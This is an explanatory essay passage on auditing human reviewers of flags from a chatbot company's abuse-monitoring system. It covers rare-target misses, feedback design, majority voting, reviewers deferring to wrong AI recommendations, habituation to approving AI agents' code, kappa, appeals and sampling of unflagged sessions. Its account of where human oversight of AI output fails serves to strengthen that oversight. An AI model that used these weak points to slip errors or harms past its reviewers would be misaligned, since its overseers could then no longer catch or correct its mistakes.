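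The six knew they were in an experiment, which may have changed how they worked. But if a company's reviewers behave the same way and it tests them on a set of cases where half are real, it would measure a catch rate of 88% and conclude that it catches 79% of all problems. On the job, where 1.8% of flags are real, the reviewers would catch 70% of the real problems flagged to them, and the company would catch 63% of all problems.

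Reviewers are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of problem. Players searching for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees spam every hour and a kidnapping plan once a year may be excellent at catching spam and poor at catching kidnapping plans, and an average over all categories would hide the difference.

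Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but are no worse at telling targets from other things. The effect was about as large in professionals as in novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

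Mind wandering may also be a large part of why reviewers miss rare problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses of rare targets. Attention also declines over a long shift, so a company should compare the share of planted cases its reviewers catch in the first and last hours.

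Most of this research used pictures, and reading a conversation is a different task. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who sort items into categories without feedback sometimes do the opposite, widening the category as examples become rarer. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real threat for weeks might start to treat angry jokes as threats. A company can find out which way its team drifts by planting harmless cases as well as real ones.

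### Feedback and practice

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and that these also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues mixed 50 practice cases in with 250 real ones and got the same benefit without more false alarms. But when people looked for both T and O and every practice case contained a T, they got better at finding T but not O. A company that plants only threats of violence therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting extortion.

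Practice on planted cases helps reviewers because it makes problems seem more common, but a fair measurement needs problems to stay as rare as they normally are. Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every case was associated with a stronger bias toward "nothing here", presumably because nearly all of the feedback confirms that a case was harmless. A sensible compromise is to start each shift with a short practice session, in which half of the cases contain real problems and reviewers get the answer after each one, and then run a few silent tests during the day.

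The mix of cases that reviewers get feedback on affects how they judge other cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people on a website where users label medical images for prizes. In every group, 20% of the unlabeled images showed cancerous blood cells. Participants got feedback only on separate images with known answers. When 50% of the feedback images showed cancer instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms.

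Epping and colleagues also asked some participants to rate how likely each image was to show cancer, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They used the images with known answers to correct each person's bias and the group's. After the correction, pooled ratings from nine people missed about 9% of cancers, compared with 28% for pooled yes-or-no answers, and the corrected ratings had a false alarm rate of about 3%. A company could let reviewers rate a threat from 0 to 100 at almost no cost.

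Majority voting can cause reviewers to miss more rare problems. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, people missed 51% of the cancers when only 10% of images showed one, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. If each reviewer catches 40% of a rare kind of threat, a majority of three independent reviewers catches 35%, while a rule that lets any one of the three escalate catches 78%.

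### When software has already suggested an answer

Reviewers who see a recommendation before they decide may follow it when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Deliberately wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

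In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. Those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no consistent difference, in line with the pay experiments described earlier.

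Some participants also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected it less often. Monitoring software likewise encourages dismissal if a reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but has to fill in a form to escalate it.

Suppose the chatbot company's AI recommends dismissing nine of the 90 real problems that reach reviewers each day. If reviewers overrule it as rarely as Beck's participants caught the conceptual errors, they catch about three of the nine. Planted cases on which the AI is right would never reveal these misses, so some planted cases should carry a wrong recommendation.

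Reviewers may defer more to AI over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality. A manager who sees reviewers disagree with the software less and less also can't tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers have become less careful, and can find out by planting errors and checking whether the reviewers catch them.

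The evidence on deference is weaker for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found deference and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the studies that had experts doing their usual work found weak effects or none. Outsourced reviewers are probably somewhere in between, since they know the job but often work in a hurry. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI agents less when they were short of time or thought little was at stake.

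Hiding the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has made a first decision removes the temptation to simply accept it, but saves less time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted work, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. By that standard, a vendor paid per closed case is badly placed to check its own work.

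### Agreement between reviewers

Companies often have two people judge the same cases and report how often they agree. When problems are rare, the agreement rate is nearly meaningless. Two reviewers who each dismissed 98% of flags at random, without reading them, would agree 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

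Two reviewers who answered at random would get a kappa of about zero. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two people checked the topics that software had assigned to 200 conversations and agreed 94.9% of the time. Because they marked about 94% of the topics as correct, chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement, and kappa was only 0.561. Kappa is unstable when one answer is much more common than the others, so a low value doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

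Two reviewers can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they follow the same bad rule or accept the same bad recommendation. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) distinguishes agreement from correctness and treats a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. Checking correctness requires an outside standard, such as the decision of a few specialists who discussed the case without seeing the reviewers' answers.

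### Appeals, time and escalations

**Decisions reversed on appeal** show wrong bans but almost no missed threats, because nobody appeals when a company dismisses a flag about them. The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose the company closes 1,000 accounts in a month, 50 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 50 users appeal, along with 30 who broke the rules, and the company decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 40% of the appealed closures, although only 5% of all the closures were wrong. If it then makes the appeal form harder to find, the number of reversals will fall even though its decisions are no better.

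**Time per case** can show that a reviewer closed a case too quickly to have read it. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word conversation takes eight minutes to read, so a reviewer who closed it in ten seconds didn't read it. Otherwise, time is a poor measure of how well someone reviewed a case. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people took and their accuracy, although their statistical model linked more time to somewhat better work. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds wandered took longer to decide that no target was present. Yu and colleagues found that the median time to a review was 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, probably because the code waited longer in a queue.

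**The escalation rate** is just as ambiguous. Reviewers who escalate few flags may be skilled, or they may be afraid of bothering a specialist. Those who escalate many may be careful, or they may be passing on anything that takes effort, as some security analysts did in the study of operations centers described earlier. Even a reviewer who escalates exactly 1.8% of flags, the share that are real problems, could be escalating the wrong ones. The rate is useful mainly for comparison. If it halves in a month while the mix of flags stays the same, someone should find out why.

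### Problems that others find later

Police, journalists, users and red teams sometimes find problems that the reviewers missed, and these misses are the hardest evidence to dispute. Suppose outsiders report 40 real problems in a quarter, and reviewers had already caught 28 of them. The estimated catch rate for software and reviewers together is then 70%, give or take 14 points. This is probably too high, because outsiders tend to notice obvious problems. It also leaves out quiet harms and those that victims never report.

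User reports are a poor substitute for sampling content directly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples from everything users saw each day, whether or not anyone flagged it. The share of views that went to harmful material correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

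Pinterest's software gives riskier posts a higher chance of selection, but every post has some chance. A post ten times as likely to be picked as another counts a tenth as much in the total, so the uneven selection doesn't bias the estimate. A language model labels the sample, and people check part of its work. Dobi and colleagues put the cost at less than a tenth of that of a process that relies only on people.

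The weak point is false alarms. If a model catches a share *r* of real problems and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless items, then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is just 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. A company that knows *r* and *f* can work out the true rate from the measured one, but only if it has tested the model on a fair sample.

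Missed problems at the chatbot company are far rarer, about one in a million unflagged sessions, so people would have to confirm everything the model finds. Suppose half of the ten daily misses are among the riskiest 1% of unflagged sessions, and a model reads all 100,000 of those. If it wrongly picks out one harmless session in 1,000, people would have about 105 cases a day to read, which would take seven hours. They would find up to five real problems, far more than they could find in that time with the random reading described earlier. The model would not read the other five, so the company should still have it read a small random sample of the remaining sessions.

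### When scores decide pay

A measure used to check people's work can stop being reliable when their income depends on it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) reports that vendors in Kenya score workers on tasks per hour, decision speed, idle time, error rates and accuracy. The scores affect bonuses, shifts, discipline and contract renewal, and workers have little chance to appeal. One former worker said that workers could lose money for disagreeing with an automated quality assessment.

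A moderator from Tigray described reviewing posts about the war there, in which news and hate speech were often hard to tell apart. Moderators still had to answer yes or no instantly, and the results lowered their scores and bonuses. The testimonies are anonymous and come from a survey shared in workers' chat groups, so they don't show how common such penalties are.

Suppose 10% of scored cases are so ambiguous that experts would split evenly on them. A reviewer who gets every clear case right and judges the ambiguous ones honestly will match the official answers about 95% of the time. If the bonus requires 98%, the only reliable way to earn it is to learn which answers the client tends to prefer. The reviewer then has a reason not to flag a new kind of abuse, because the official answer for it is still "no violation".

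Clients reasonably reply that without scores they can't tell good reviewing from bad. Because so few flags are real, a vendor whose staff dismissed every flag unread would produce reports much like those of a careful competitor. Scores can also protect workers, since without them a team leader may renew the contracts of friends.

The client should keep the scores but change how it uses them. It can score only cases on which several experts agreed, accept "unsure" as an answer to the rest, and let reviewers challenge the official answer. It can judge the vendor on the whole team's result and use individual scores to decide who needs training. If it must act against individuals, it should wait for a repeated poor result. About four of 92 equally good reviewers would miss eight of 40 planted cases by luck in one quarter, but the chance that any of them would do so in both that quarter and the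 next is only about 15%.

### What to ask for

A buyer can write these requests into a vendor's contract, an auditor can make them a condition of a good report, and a regulator may be able to compel an answer.

| Ask to see | Because |
|---|---|
| Catch rates on planted cases for each kind of harm, with the number of cases | An average hides the rare kinds that reviewers miss most |
| The share of real problems among the flags reviewers saw during the test | A test full of real problems makes reviewers look better than they are |
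| Results on cases where the software recommended the wrong decision | Reviewers may simply follow the software |
| Catch rates by hour of the shift | Attention declines |
| Kappa, and accuracy against a panel of specialists | Reviewers can agree and all be wrong |
| The results of a search through unflagged sessions | Reviewers never see what the software lets through |
| Decisions, appeals and reversals as separate numbers | A reversal rate changes with who appeals |
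| Problems that outsiders reported, and whether anyone had reviewed them earlier | Internal tests include only the problems someone thought of |
| The rules that link scores to pay and contracts | Reviewers may be guessing the official answer |

The third request has some support in law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people who oversee an AI system to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. The article applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, which may not include a chatbot's abuse monitoring. Awareness is also hard to measure, unlike the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject.

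An auditor shouldn't rely only on tests the company designed, and can write its own cases and have the company insert them without telling the vendor. Spread over four weeks, 385 cases come to about one per reviewer per week, too few to make real problems seem noticeably more common.
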